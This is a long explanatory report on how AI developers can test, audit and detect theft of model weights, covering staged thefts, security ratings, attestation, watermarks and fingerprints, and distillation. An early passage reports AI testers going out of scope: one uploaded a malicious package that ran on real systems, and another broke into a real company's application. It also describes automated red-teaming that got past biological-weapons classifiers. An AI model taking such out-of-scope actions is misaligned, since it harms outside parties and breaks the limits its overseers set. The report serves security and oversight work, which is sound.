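Staging 59 thefts with human testers would take a lot of skilled labour, and AI could make it much cheaper. The clearest numbers come from Anthropic's October update, which compared an automated system with people who had tried to get past the company's biological-weapons classifiers for a bounty. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic judged that this completed its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming." But getting past a classifier is a different job from getting a file out of a guarded network, so we can learn little about weight theft from the result.

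By June 2025, Anthropic's researchers had found that language models without special security training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines with the right toolkit. In April 2026, the company said Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in real software and write working exploits without human direction. The Next Web (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, this costs far less than commercial penetration tests usually do. Hacktron AI also used Claude in its break-in at OpenAI, a frontier developer.

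AI tools that can find unknown flaws during a test narrow one of the gaps between testers and states, because a team using them has less need of a stockpile of exploits and can try many more routes in 14 weeks. AI-run tests also resemble current attacks more closely than purely human ones do. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted over the previous six months in which suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals used Claude. The same tools make older results less reassuring, because a network that held out against a human team in 2024 may not hold out against an AI-assisted one now. They also don't help testers imitate a state's use of bribery or planted employees.

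AI testers have also broken the rules of engagement by going out of scope. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, treating this as part of a simulation. In about an hour, the package ran on 15 real systems. Another model, unable to reach its fictional target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. In a staged theft, a similar mistake could send out the real weights instead of the dummy file. The developer would have to keep the real weights out of the agent's reach, which makes the exercise safer but less realistic.

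## Third-party security audits

Auditors can check more than penetration testers can, because they also read the company's records, inspect its settings and question its staff. But people use the word "audit" for at least three different jobs. Auditors may check that a company has certain controls and uses them, or they may judge which thieves its defences would stop. In a compromise assessment, they search the network for an intruder who is already there. Only a compromise assessment looks for past theft, and a developer that says it passed an audit usually means one of the other two kinds.

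### Checking that controls exist and operate

Companies that sell online services often show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. SOC 2 is a framework from the US accountants' professional body. The company describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three months to a year. For example, if the company says a manager approves every request for access to a server, the auditor takes a sample of requests from that period and asks to see the approvals.

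ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to list its risks, choose controls to deal with them, justify leaving out any control on the standard's own list, and keep reviewing the result. A certification body checks this work. The certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller annual audits in between.

A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate is decent evidence that a developer isn't careless about security, but both have gaps as evidence that its weights haven't been stolen. The company decides which systems the audit covers. Customers ask for these documents because they worry about their own data, so the company may include the service they use and leave out the cluster where it trains its next model. The system description in a SOC 2 report or the scope on an ISO certificate shows which systems were covered.

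Audits can also miss rare failures because auditors check only a sample of records. Suppose a company granted 5,000 access requests in a year and skipped the approval for 1% of them. An auditor who checks 25 requests has a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong. That is good enough to show that the control mostly works, but a thief would need only one of the 50 unapproved requests.

Auditors also tend to check whether staff followed a procedure, which is easier than checking whether the procedure would catch a thief. In December 2023, Google's investigator questioned Linwei Ding about his uploads, Ding signed a statement, and the case was closed. An auditor checking whether Google followed up on its alerts could have counted this as a success, even though the interview did not expose the theft.

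### Rating the defences against a class of thief

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a company could probably stop. An assessor who rates a company SL3 judges that it would probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, which helps in estimating p, the chance of theft, for those groups. Because the rating is a forecast, it can support the claim that the weights will not be stolen, but it can't show whether they already have been.

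An assessor needs more evidence to show that a company has reached a security level than to show that it hasn't. A single serious gap rules out SL3, for example, but confirming SL3 requires examining every important route to the weights, and RAND lists 38 kinds of attack.

Assessors also lack an agreed method, so two of them could apply the same RAND scale to the same company and reach different results. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked the work most needed in AI security. They placed protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and their systems seventh in importance.

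### Searching for an intruder

In a compromise assessment, investigators collect records of running programs, logins and outgoing connections, and sometimes the contents of memory, from as many of the company's machines as they can. They compare these with the known tools and internet addresses of hacking groups, then look for anything odd, such as an administrator's account in use while its owner was on holiday, or a single server that sends data to an address no other machine contacts. If they find an intruder, they still have to work out whether the intruder took the weights.

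A search for traces of an intrusion is the most direct evidence an audit can give that no theft has happened, but investigators can find only traces that still exist. A thief who copied the weights and then deleted the tools may have left traces only in logs that the company no longer has. Hidden malware such as BRICKSTORM may escape a search that relies on standard security tools. An employee who copied the weights with a valid account may have left no hacking tools to find.

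In the earlier example, a developer whose monitoring had detected nothing still faced a 15% chance that a state service had its weights. If a compromise assessment would find 40% of the thefts that monitoring missed, a clean result would lower that chance to about 10%. If it would find only 20% of them, a clean result would lower the chance to about 12%. The 20% rate may be more realistic for a state service, because investigators often work from the same logs as the company's own staff, and the thefts that staff missed are harder to find than average.

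Finding no sign of theft means little without details of the search, such as what share of machines the investigators examined, whether these included backups and partners' data centres, how far back the logs went, and how many anomalies they could not explain.

| Type of audit | What auditors examine | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Whether the company has controls and uses them | Weakly, that no theft will happen or that the developer would notice one |
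| Rating on RAND's scale | Whether the defences would stop a given class of thief | That no theft by that class will happen |
| Compromise assessment | Traces of an intruder | That no theft has happened |

### The AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can do any of these jobs superficially or in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. At the lowest level, auditors rely largely on what the company tells them, while at the highest they should be able to reach the right conclusion even if the company is trying to deceive them.

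| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | Feasible | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | The model through an API; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Now | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; past incidents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
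| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, systems and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

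The costs are loose estimates. The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and those for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

That recommendation would produce only limited evidence about theft. An AAL-1 auditor who spends three weeks sending questions to a model learns almost nothing about where the company stores its weights. At AAL-2, auditors can find basic failures of security controls in the areas they sample. They also receive information on past incidents, which could have revealed the 2023 break-in that OpenAI described to its staff but not to the public. Auditors directly verify all the important parts of a company's information security only at AAL-3 and above.

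Brundage and colleagues also warn against judging a company by the part that is easiest to inspect. A developer may protect its public API with strong logins, rate limits and abuse monitoring while leaving its training systems, weight storage and internal code much more exposed. An auditor who examined only the API would badly misjudge the company's security, because a thief could steal the weights through the other systems. The same mistake can happen when a company keeps many versions of a model. The auditor may examine the flagship version while a customer's data centre holds a custom copy under weaker protection.

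The levels mainly measure how well auditors could detect a company's mistakes and lies. Undetected theft is a different problem, because an honest company may not know about it. The methods that Brundage and colleagues list for the four levels don't include a search for intruders, although the access at AAL-3 would allow a very good one. A developer that wants an audit to support the premise that its weights haven't been stolen should ask specifically for a compromise assessment.

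### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters said it couldn't independently verify the report, according to Faisal. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3."

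The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 is easy to miss. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, writes "at or below" in the article, but the summary puts both companies below. A company just below SL3 has some gap in its defences against criminals or insiders, but the press accounts don't identify one.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) credits RAND only with writing the standards that the reviewers used, so Anthropic's reply is the main source for the claim that RAND was the reviewer.

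If Anthropic is right about access, the rating is less certain, and the true level could be higher or lower. An outsider might rate the company too low because they don't know about a control it has kept secret. They might also rate it too high because they read that a second employee must approve all access to the weights, but never learned of an old server where the rule doesn't apply.

Without inside access, it is harder to show that a company has reached a security level than to show that it hasn't. Suppose SL3 depends on ten measures that outsiders can't inspect, and each has an independent 90% chance of being in place. The chance that all ten are in place is about 35%, but one well-documented gap could be enough to show that the company falls short. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the reviewers found such a gap or just couldn't confirm that every measure was in place.

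*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, also describes frontier AI companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3. This adds some support, but less than a second inspection would, because outside observers may all rely on the same public documents.

There is less disagreement about state attackers. *OpenAI και Anthropic* (Κυανούρας, 2026), a Greek account of the story, reports that Anthropic accepts it needs to invest more to counter advanced state threats. Even a full SL3 rating would not support a claim that a leading intelligence service couldn't steal the weights. The dispute matters most for claims about criminals and insiders, and Anthropic could largely settle it by giving an independent assessor full access and publishing the resulting level, the date of the assessment and the systems covered.

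### The SL5 Standard

An auditor needs requirements specific enough that a company can fail them. In 2024, RAND described SL5 as a level that nobody could yet reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) begins to turn that level into detailed requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the attack.

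The design centres on "Weight Enclaves", the only systems with direct access to the most sensitive models. Each enclave is in a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Its machines run only software that the company has tested, approved and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth should prevent the weights from leaving even if other defences fail, and staff must move anything too large for that limit on encrypted physical media. Two people must approve any critical operation on the models.

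An auditor can check much of this directly by tracing the cables, measuring the highest rate at which data can leave, trying to run an unsigned program, and asking who approved the last transfer. These checks produce clearer results than auditing whether a developer has kept a promise to take "appropriate security measures".

The current version, 0.1, is a preliminary draft. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's large catalogue of security controls, so it lists mainly what a company would have to add or change. It also concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 needs many other controls, so a company could meet every requirement in the draft and still fall short of SL5. They also leave open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance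 network link can be secured against a state attacker.

The draft's most obvious weakness for independent auditing is that it adapts US intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms but lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit them. An outside auditor would have to take over that role, or at least repeat the inspection. Security staff from the companies also helped with the draft. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement. Their help probably makes the requirements more practical, but it also gives the companies a say in requirements they may later have to meet.

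No developer is publicly known to be near SL5. For now, an auditor could use the draft to check preparations, such as whether a company that says it wants SL5 by 2028 has ordered suitable chips and designed suitable buildings.

### Evidence from the hardware

Hardware attestation can show what software a server is running, whereas a policy document shows what the company intends to run. The maker of the server's chip stores a secret key inside it. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip uses its secret key to sign the number and the fingerprint together. The auditor checks the signature with a matching public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software. Because the random number is new each time, an intruder can't reuse an old answer.

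A company can use the same mechanism to protect the weights by encrypting them and releasing the decryption key only to chips that prove they are running approved software. Someone who copies the encrypted file from a disk can't use it without the key. The auditor can therefore concentrate on where the key is and who can reach it, though a key is small enough for a thief to smuggle out in a few dozen of the model's answers.

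Experts seem to value confidential computing, which uses protected areas of hardware to keep data secret while it is being processed. It ranked fourth in importance in Gekker and colleagues' exercise, three places above auditing protocols.

Current chips fall short of what SL5 would need. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell AI chips depend on a protected part of the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw there could undermine both. Manufacturers also don't design against physical attacks. And a thief may be able to send out data without forbidden software, by combining approved operations in a certain order. One proposed remedy is to approve only larger blocks of code that someone has verified can't leak data, alone or together.

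Attestation also covers only the machines that take part. It can't reveal a copy of the weights on a forgotten server or show whether someone copied them before the company installed the chips. Brundage and colleagues reserve attestation for AAL-4, alongside unannounced inspections and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering.

### Auditors who depend on the company

The company usually chooses its auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Under these conditions, even honest auditors can produce a misleading record. Suppose a company has a serious weakness that each audit has a 60% chance of finding. A single audit would miss it 40% of the time, but if the company can commission three independent audits and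 publish only a clean one, it has a 78% chance of getting at least one clean report.

Brundage and colleagues propose public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and the companies they audit, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies, that could withdraw accreditation. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they say the auditor should count this against it.

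These remedies would have to work in a small field where the same people often sell audits and advise on them. Gekker and colleagues recommend more auditing, and three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and audits to AI developers. Two of the three co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit if others adopt its recommendations, and RAND gave reviewers this disclosure and asked them to look for bias. That is a sensible precaution, and the recommendation may well be right. But an auditor of weight security who is described as independent may also have helped to write the standard, or may hope to win work from the audited developer next year.

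Even a well-run audit can omit information relevant to past theft, because auditors normally let a company fix problems before they publish. If the auditor found in May that a server with the weights was open to the internet, and the company closed it in June, a clean report in July could be accurate. The fix makes future theft less likely, but someone could have used the opening before then. A safety case needs to include the original finding, how long the weakness existed, and whether anyone searched the logs for signs that it was used.

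### Findings that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues write that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI companies change their systems constantly. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. For weight security, a finding might hold only as long as the company keeps its weights at three named sites and gives no new partner a copy. If the company added a fourth site, it would have to treat the finding as expired until someone had inspected the new site.

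One proposal is to match the frequency of checks to the pace of change, with a thorough review of general security once or twice a year, extra reviews after events such as a new model or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of settings that change daily. An annual review alone would be too infrequent for weights, since staff can create a new copy in an afternoon.

Findings can also go out of date even if nothing at the company has changed. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports. Earlier in the year, an auditor may have accepted that a lost backup was harmless because it was encrypted. Without knowing which algorithms the discoveries affect, the auditor can't tell whether that conclusion still holds. Intelligence services may keep encrypted files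 until they can read them, so the theft of an encrypted copy belongs in the audit report even if the thief can't use it yet.

### The risk of letting auditors in

An auditor's access gives thieves another route into the company. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) classifies the risks of giving outsiders access to AI models, drawing on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. The risks include theft of the model, stolen login details, accidental leaks, and access that remains open after the work has finished. The paper rates the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, from sending questions to a model to using the developer's computing infrastructure. The project, which Google supported, deals with people who evaluate models, but security auditors pose many of the same risks.

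An audit can therefore raise p, the prior chance of theft, as well as d, the chance of detecting a theft. In the state service example, p is 20%, d is 0.3, and the chance of theft is 15% if nobody detects one. If an audit raises d to 0.4 and leaves p unchanged, that 15% falls to about 13%. But if the auditors' access adds more than about 2.6 percentage points to p, it rises above 15% despite the better detection.

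Hurel and colleagues recommend giving outsiders only the access they need, for a limited time, and planning as if an intruder will get in. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored company laptops, and dividing the work so that no auditor sees everything. Secure hardware could let auditors run tests on a model without being able to copy it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

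Auditors looking for evidence of theft rarely need access to the weights. They need to question staff and read logs, network plans and access lists. These documents would still help a thief plan a break-in, so auditors should read them on site and leave them there. A firm that audits several developers should take particular care with its notes, since an intruder who obtained them could learn how to attack all of those developers.

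## Signs of theft that appear outside the company

A developer may also learn of a theft from what happens to the copy afterwards. The thief might publish the weights or try to sell them, someone might recognise the model's behaviour in another company's product, or an informant or intelligence service might report who has the copy. These signs don't depend on the developer's logs, so they could reveal a theft long after monitoring missed it.

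### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, with researchers it approved case by case. The next month, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly, as CyberScoop reported. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* describes this as the first public leak of a major tech firm's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak and seems to have sent takedown requests. A GitHub page with the model went offline, but 4chan users already claimed to be running LLaMA on their own machines.

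In early 2024, the model Miqu-1-70B appeared on 4chan. In users' tests, it performed about as well as or better than the best open model from the French developer Mistral, according to The Decoder. Some users guessed that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, VentureBeat reported.

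The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model came to light because someone posted the weights publicly. Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers, Mistral had given its model to a customer, and neither leak is known to have involved a break-in. The leaks therefore do not contradict the statement that no theft of weights has been publicly confirmed, if "theft" means taking weights that the developer never shared.

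The distinction matters less for a misuse safety case, which holds only if nobody outside the developer's control has the weights. Each leak broke this condition for the leaked model. A developer that gives its weights to partners or customers should therefore include leaks by those recipients in p, the prior chance of theft.

### Thieves who keep the copy private

A state that wants to use a stolen model has no reason to publish it. It can run the model on its own isolated servers, for example to look for software flaws, and nobody outside can download the weights, query the model or read its answers. A company could likewise let only its own engineers use the copy. Rivals might notice the company improving quickly, but good research would look the same from outside.

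Suppose that 40% of crime syndicates with stolen weights would offer them somewhere the developer would notice within a year, but only 2% of state services would. In the earlier examples, the starting chance of theft was 5% by a syndicate and 20% by a state service. If the developer notices no such offer for a year, the chance falls to about 3% for the syndicate but only to 19.7% for the state service.

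Anyone can claim to have the weights, so an offer to sell them doesn't prove theft. The developer, or someone posing as a buyer, can ask for a small piece of the file. A few thousand numbers that match the original would be almost impossible to produce by chance.

### Recognising an altered copy

A thief can retrain the weights, merge them with another model's or compress them, so that the file no longer matches the original. The developer can recognise such a copy by a fingerprint, which is a measurable property that a model shares with its descendants, or by a watermark, which is a pattern the developer planted beforehand. Depending on the method, the developer needs the suspect model's weights, the ability to send it questions, or only some text it has written.

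Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark that can be read only with access to the weights. The developer encodes a 128-bit message recording where and when a copy was made, adds bits for error correction, and spreads the result over randomly chosen weights in one layer by changing each very slightly. Someone who later obtains a suspected stolen copy and knows which weights to check can read the message. The developer could use it to identify the server the copy came from and decide which old logs to search. Computing the watermark takes about a tenth of a second on one AI chip, so each server's copy could have its own message.

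After Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the watermark's raw bits were wrong, and they recovered the whole message. The error rate may have been close to the most their error-correcting code could correct, though. A code of the type they name corrects about 7 errors in a block of 511 bits, or 1.4%, so the actual error rate must have been well below 3% unless they used shorter blocks. The fine-tuning was also light compared with the 1 billion tokens they used in the same paper to repair a heavily compressed model, as a thief might do after smuggling it out in compressed form. They didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

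If the model has no planted mark, the developer can compare its weights or internal activity with those of the suspect model. *FNF* (2026) compares internal activity, which also works when someone has added layers to a copied model to pass it off as original (called "weight repackaging" in the paper). *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses patterns linked to a model's refusals. Its method identified 76 derived models with high accuracy and withstood fine-tuning and merging, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's alignment. This is a serious weakness because someone who steals a model for misuse will probably remove its refusals first.

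A suspect model in a commercial product is harder to test, since the developer can usually only send it questions. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, use the fact that related models tend to give similar probabilities to the same words, even when random sampling makes their answers differ. The developer collects the suspect's answers to prompts about topics such as logic, code and mathematics. It then calculates how probable each token would have been under its own model and under several unrelated public models. A small neural network condenses these probabilities into a form that can be compared, and the result is

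score = p_s × s

where s is the suspect's similarity to the developer's model and p_s is high only if the suspect is closer to that model than to the public ones.

Yang and colleagues tested this on copies changed in various ways, including fine-tuning, merging and compression. With the false-positive rate set at 3%, the test detected 89% to 93% of copies of three reasoning models. Five other methods that use only a model's answers detected 33% to 76%. On three standard chat models, the test detected 54%, 87% and 100% of copies. HuRef, an older method that compares the weights directly, detected 89% to 92% of copies across all six models.

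A 3% false-positive rate is too high for searching a whole market. Suppose a developer tests 200 products, one of which runs a stolen copy, and the test has this false-positive rate and catches 90% of copies. The developer should expect about six false alarms, so a product the test flags has only about a 13% chance of being the stolen one, which would justify a closer look but not an accusation.

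Secret prompts can give much stronger evidence. The developer trains its model to give a specific, unusual answer to a prompt that nobody else knows, then tries the prompt on the suspect model. In *DNF* (2026), every secret prompt produced the secret answer on the unaltered model, none did on unrelated models, and only 3 of 10,000 ordinary prompts triggered it.

Researchers disagree on how well these planted answers survive further training, partly because they use different methods and data. In *DNF*, 62% to 91% of the planted answers still worked after fine-tuning. In *KinGuard* (2026), two rounds of training on ordinary data completely erased one older kind of fingerprint and made another unreliable. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that nearly all fingerprinted models with 3 or 7 billion parameters kept their fingerprints after three rounds. A developer would have to test its own fingerprint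 on its own model, including against deliberate attempts to remove it.

Sometimes the developer has only text that it suspects came from a stolen copy. Many text watermarks work by changing how the server picks each word, but a thief who runs the model on other machines can skip that step. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a watermark placed in the weights instead, in a few of the sub-networks, or experts, of a mixture-of-experts model.

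A secret number selects a list of "green" tokens and a few experts, such as three out of 1,020 candidates in one Qwen model. The developer trains these experts to favour green tokens. To check a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model to find where the secret experts would have been active, then tests whether green tokens are unusually common there. Across eight models, the method detected 92.5% of watermarked texts on average, at a target false positive rate of 1%. It lowered benchmark accuracy by 0.4% on average. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning intended to remove the watermark, the detection rate fell to between 60% and 66%.

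The figures below aren't directly comparable, because *DNF* counts secret prompts that still work, while the other percentages are shares of models or texts caught.

| Method | Access the test needs | Result | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic watermark (Brown and colleagues) | Weights | Full message recovered | Still recovered after 1.2 million tokens |
| HuRef (tested by Yang and colleagues) | Weights | 89–92% caught, 3% false positives | Fine-tuned copies already included |
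| Token probabilities (Yang and colleagues) | Questions and answers | 54–100% caught, 3% false positives | Fine-tuned copies already included |
| Secret prompts (*DNF*) | Questions and answers | 100% worked, 0.03% false activations | 62–91% |
| Watermarked experts (te Lintelo and colleagues) | Text only | 92.5% caught, 1% false positives | 60–66% |

None of these methods can find a model that a state keeps to itself. Text from such a model might still reach the developer, for example in propaganda. But if the developer's paid service runs on the same watermarked weights, the text could also have come from an ordinary customer.

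### Why distillation confuses the evidence

A rival's model can resemble the original even if the rival never had the original's weights. The rival may have distilled the original by training on answers collected through fraudulent accounts, a practice that Mahmood described in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. The new model can pick up the original's knowledge, style and ways of reasoning, as well as a watermark. After distilling a watermarked model into a new one with a different architecture, te Lintelo and colleagues still detected the watermark in 79% to 81% of texts.

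US agencies have described distillation on a scale that makes this a practical problem. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The companies hid where their requests came from by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations."

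The agencies' summary and their accounts of individual companies concern only answers obtained from the models. Neither these nor the longer description of techniques and defences in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) alleges that anyone stole weights.

The advisory's silence about stolen weights is weak evidence that none were stolen, since the advisory is about distillation and the agencies might keep what they knew about a theft secret. Its details also call for some caution. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government knew of the campaigns but present no direct evidence that it directed them.

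The campaigns themselves may be slightly better evidence that these companies didn't have the weights. A company with a stolen copy of Fable 5 could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines, without paying for proxies or risking a ban. But an intelligence service could have the weights without sharing them with these companies. A company might also distil one model while holding stolen weights for another.

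To tell theft from distillation, a developer has to distinguish whose weights a model descends from and whose answers it was trained on. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) makes the same distinction. If a rival publishes its weights, as several Chinese companies do, the developer can compare them directly with its own. If the developer has never released its model, clear evidence of shared weights would point to theft or a leak. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for distillation that uses the suspect model's weights and queries to the original model, but evaluates it on image models rather than language models.

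If the rival offers only a paid service, a watermark that doesn't survive distillation is more useful than one that does. te Lintelo and colleagues list PathMark, which reacts only to secret inputs, as a watermark that survives theft but not distillation. They count this as a disadvantage because they want to trace every kind of copy, but it could be an advantage for a safety case. A developer could plant both kinds of watermark. If it then found only the one that survives distillation, the rival would more likely have trained on the developer's model's answers than stolen its weights, though a thief might have erased the other mark by fine-tuning.

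The developer's own records can also help explain why a product resembles its model. The product may be passing customers' questions to the real model through a reseller. To check, the developer can send the product an unusual question and search its own logs for it. If the question turns up, the product is relaying requests, which explains the resemblance without a stolen copy. If the product closely resembles a model that the developer has used only internally, distillation through the public service can't explain the resemblance.

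A careful thief can also use the stolen model to generate answers on private servers, train a new model on them and sell only the new one. The new model doesn't contain the stolen weights, so comparing its weights with the developer's would not link the two models, and tests of its answers would point to distillation. The developer might then spend months looking for fraudulent accounts that never existed. Finding no suspicious accounts would be a reason to consider theft, although the developer may have missed some, since the advisory describes companies that work hard to hide their accounts.

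### What informants and governments may know

Someone close to the thief may report the theft. Google found the full extent of Linwei Ding's copying only after an outsider reported his start-up's presentation in Beijing. A defector from an intelligence service could reveal a theft that no technical test would find, but few people may know about the operation, and they risk severe punishment for talking. A developer can check such a story against details that an outsider wouldn't know, such as the structure of the file or the date of an unexplained transfer.

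Intelligence agencies might also intercept officials discussing a stolen model or find its weights on a foreign server. This is probably the best chance of discovering that a state is using the weights privately, but it helps the developer only if the agency shares what it finds.

US agencies warn AI companies about some threats. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based groups of large-scale distillation. PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times, reported that the White House also planned to share information with American AI companies and help them coordinate their response. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists public warnings, including the September advisory and an October guide to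 handling incidents during "Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation."

These warnings don't show that the government knew about distillation before the companies did. In February, OpenAI told a House committee about DeepSeek's methods, and Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Toner (2026) cited reports from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic when she testified about distillation to a Senate committee in April. The September advisory also drew on industry disclosures. It says DeepSeek's campaign began in late 2024, almost two years before the advisory was published, though officials may have warned companies privately in the meantime.

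No government is publicly known to have told a frontier developer that someone had stolen its weights. An agency that had evidence of such a theft might stay quiet to protect a source or because it was still unsure. Or it might tell a few of the developer's executives on condition that they keep it secret, and outsiders reading the developer's safety case might then not learn of the theft.

Suppose a US agency learns of 30% of thefts by a foreign state and promptly tells the developer about 60% of those. The chance of a warning after a theft is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. In the earlier example, there was still a 15% chance that a state service had the weights after the developer's monitoring found nothing. Receiving no warning lowers that to about 13%, assuming the agency is no less likely to learn of thefts that the monitoring missed.

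A developer can get more evidence from the government by asking for it. An agency could confirm in writing that it has searched its intelligence on named groups for signs of stolen weights, give the date of the search, and state whether it would be allowed to tell the developer if it found any. A reply that it had found nothing would be better evidence than the lack of a warning, because the developer would at least know that the agency had looked.

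## What a safety case can claim about theft

Monitoring, tests, audits and outside signs can lower the chance that someone else holds the weights, but they can't bring it to zero. A developer writing a misuse safety case can deal with the remaining chance in four ways, illustrated here with invented wordings.

| Approach | Sample wording | Evidence it needs | Main defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no theft | "This case applies only while nobody outside our control holds the weights." | A separate argument about security | Somebody does hold them |
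| Name the thieves | "The chance that a crime syndicate holds a usable copy is below 1%. We make no claim about state services." | Tests, staged thefts and searches that match what syndicates can do | A thief outside the claim passes the copy on |
| Add theft to the risk | "Including the chance of theft, the yearly risk of a catastrophe is below 0.2%." | Estimates, for each class of thief, of the chance of theft and the harm that would follow | The estimates are badly wrong |
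| Detect and respond | "We would stop at least 60% of syndicates' attempts before the copy was complete." | Timed exercises that include the response | The alarm comes after the thief has a complete copy |

### Assumptions and exclusions

A safety case can reasonably assume that no theft has happened if another document defends that assumption. The team that tests the classifiers may know little about network security, and it can leave that argument to colleagues as long as somebody combines the two. Otherwise, the case shows only that risk is low if the weights have not been stolen, which is roughly what the example by Clymer and colleagues shows. Whoever decides on a release needs to know the overall risk, including the risk from theft.

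A claim about named thieves is easier to test, but it has to specify which models it covers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and that it doesn't plan to release. Outsiders can't buy access to it, so theft may be their only way to get it. A safety case that covers only released models would leave out the weights a thief might want most.

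The capabilities of each class of thief also change. According to ai.rud.is's summary of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects model capabilities to improve faster than defences, making motivated attackers too sophisticated to stop reliably. A crime syndicate with AI tools may soon be able to carry out attacks that RAND's 2024 scale attributed only to states. A safety case's claim would stay accurate for longer if it specified the thief's budget, staff and access to unknown software flaws, since what a "crime syndicate" can do will have changed in two years.

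### Adding theft to the risk estimate

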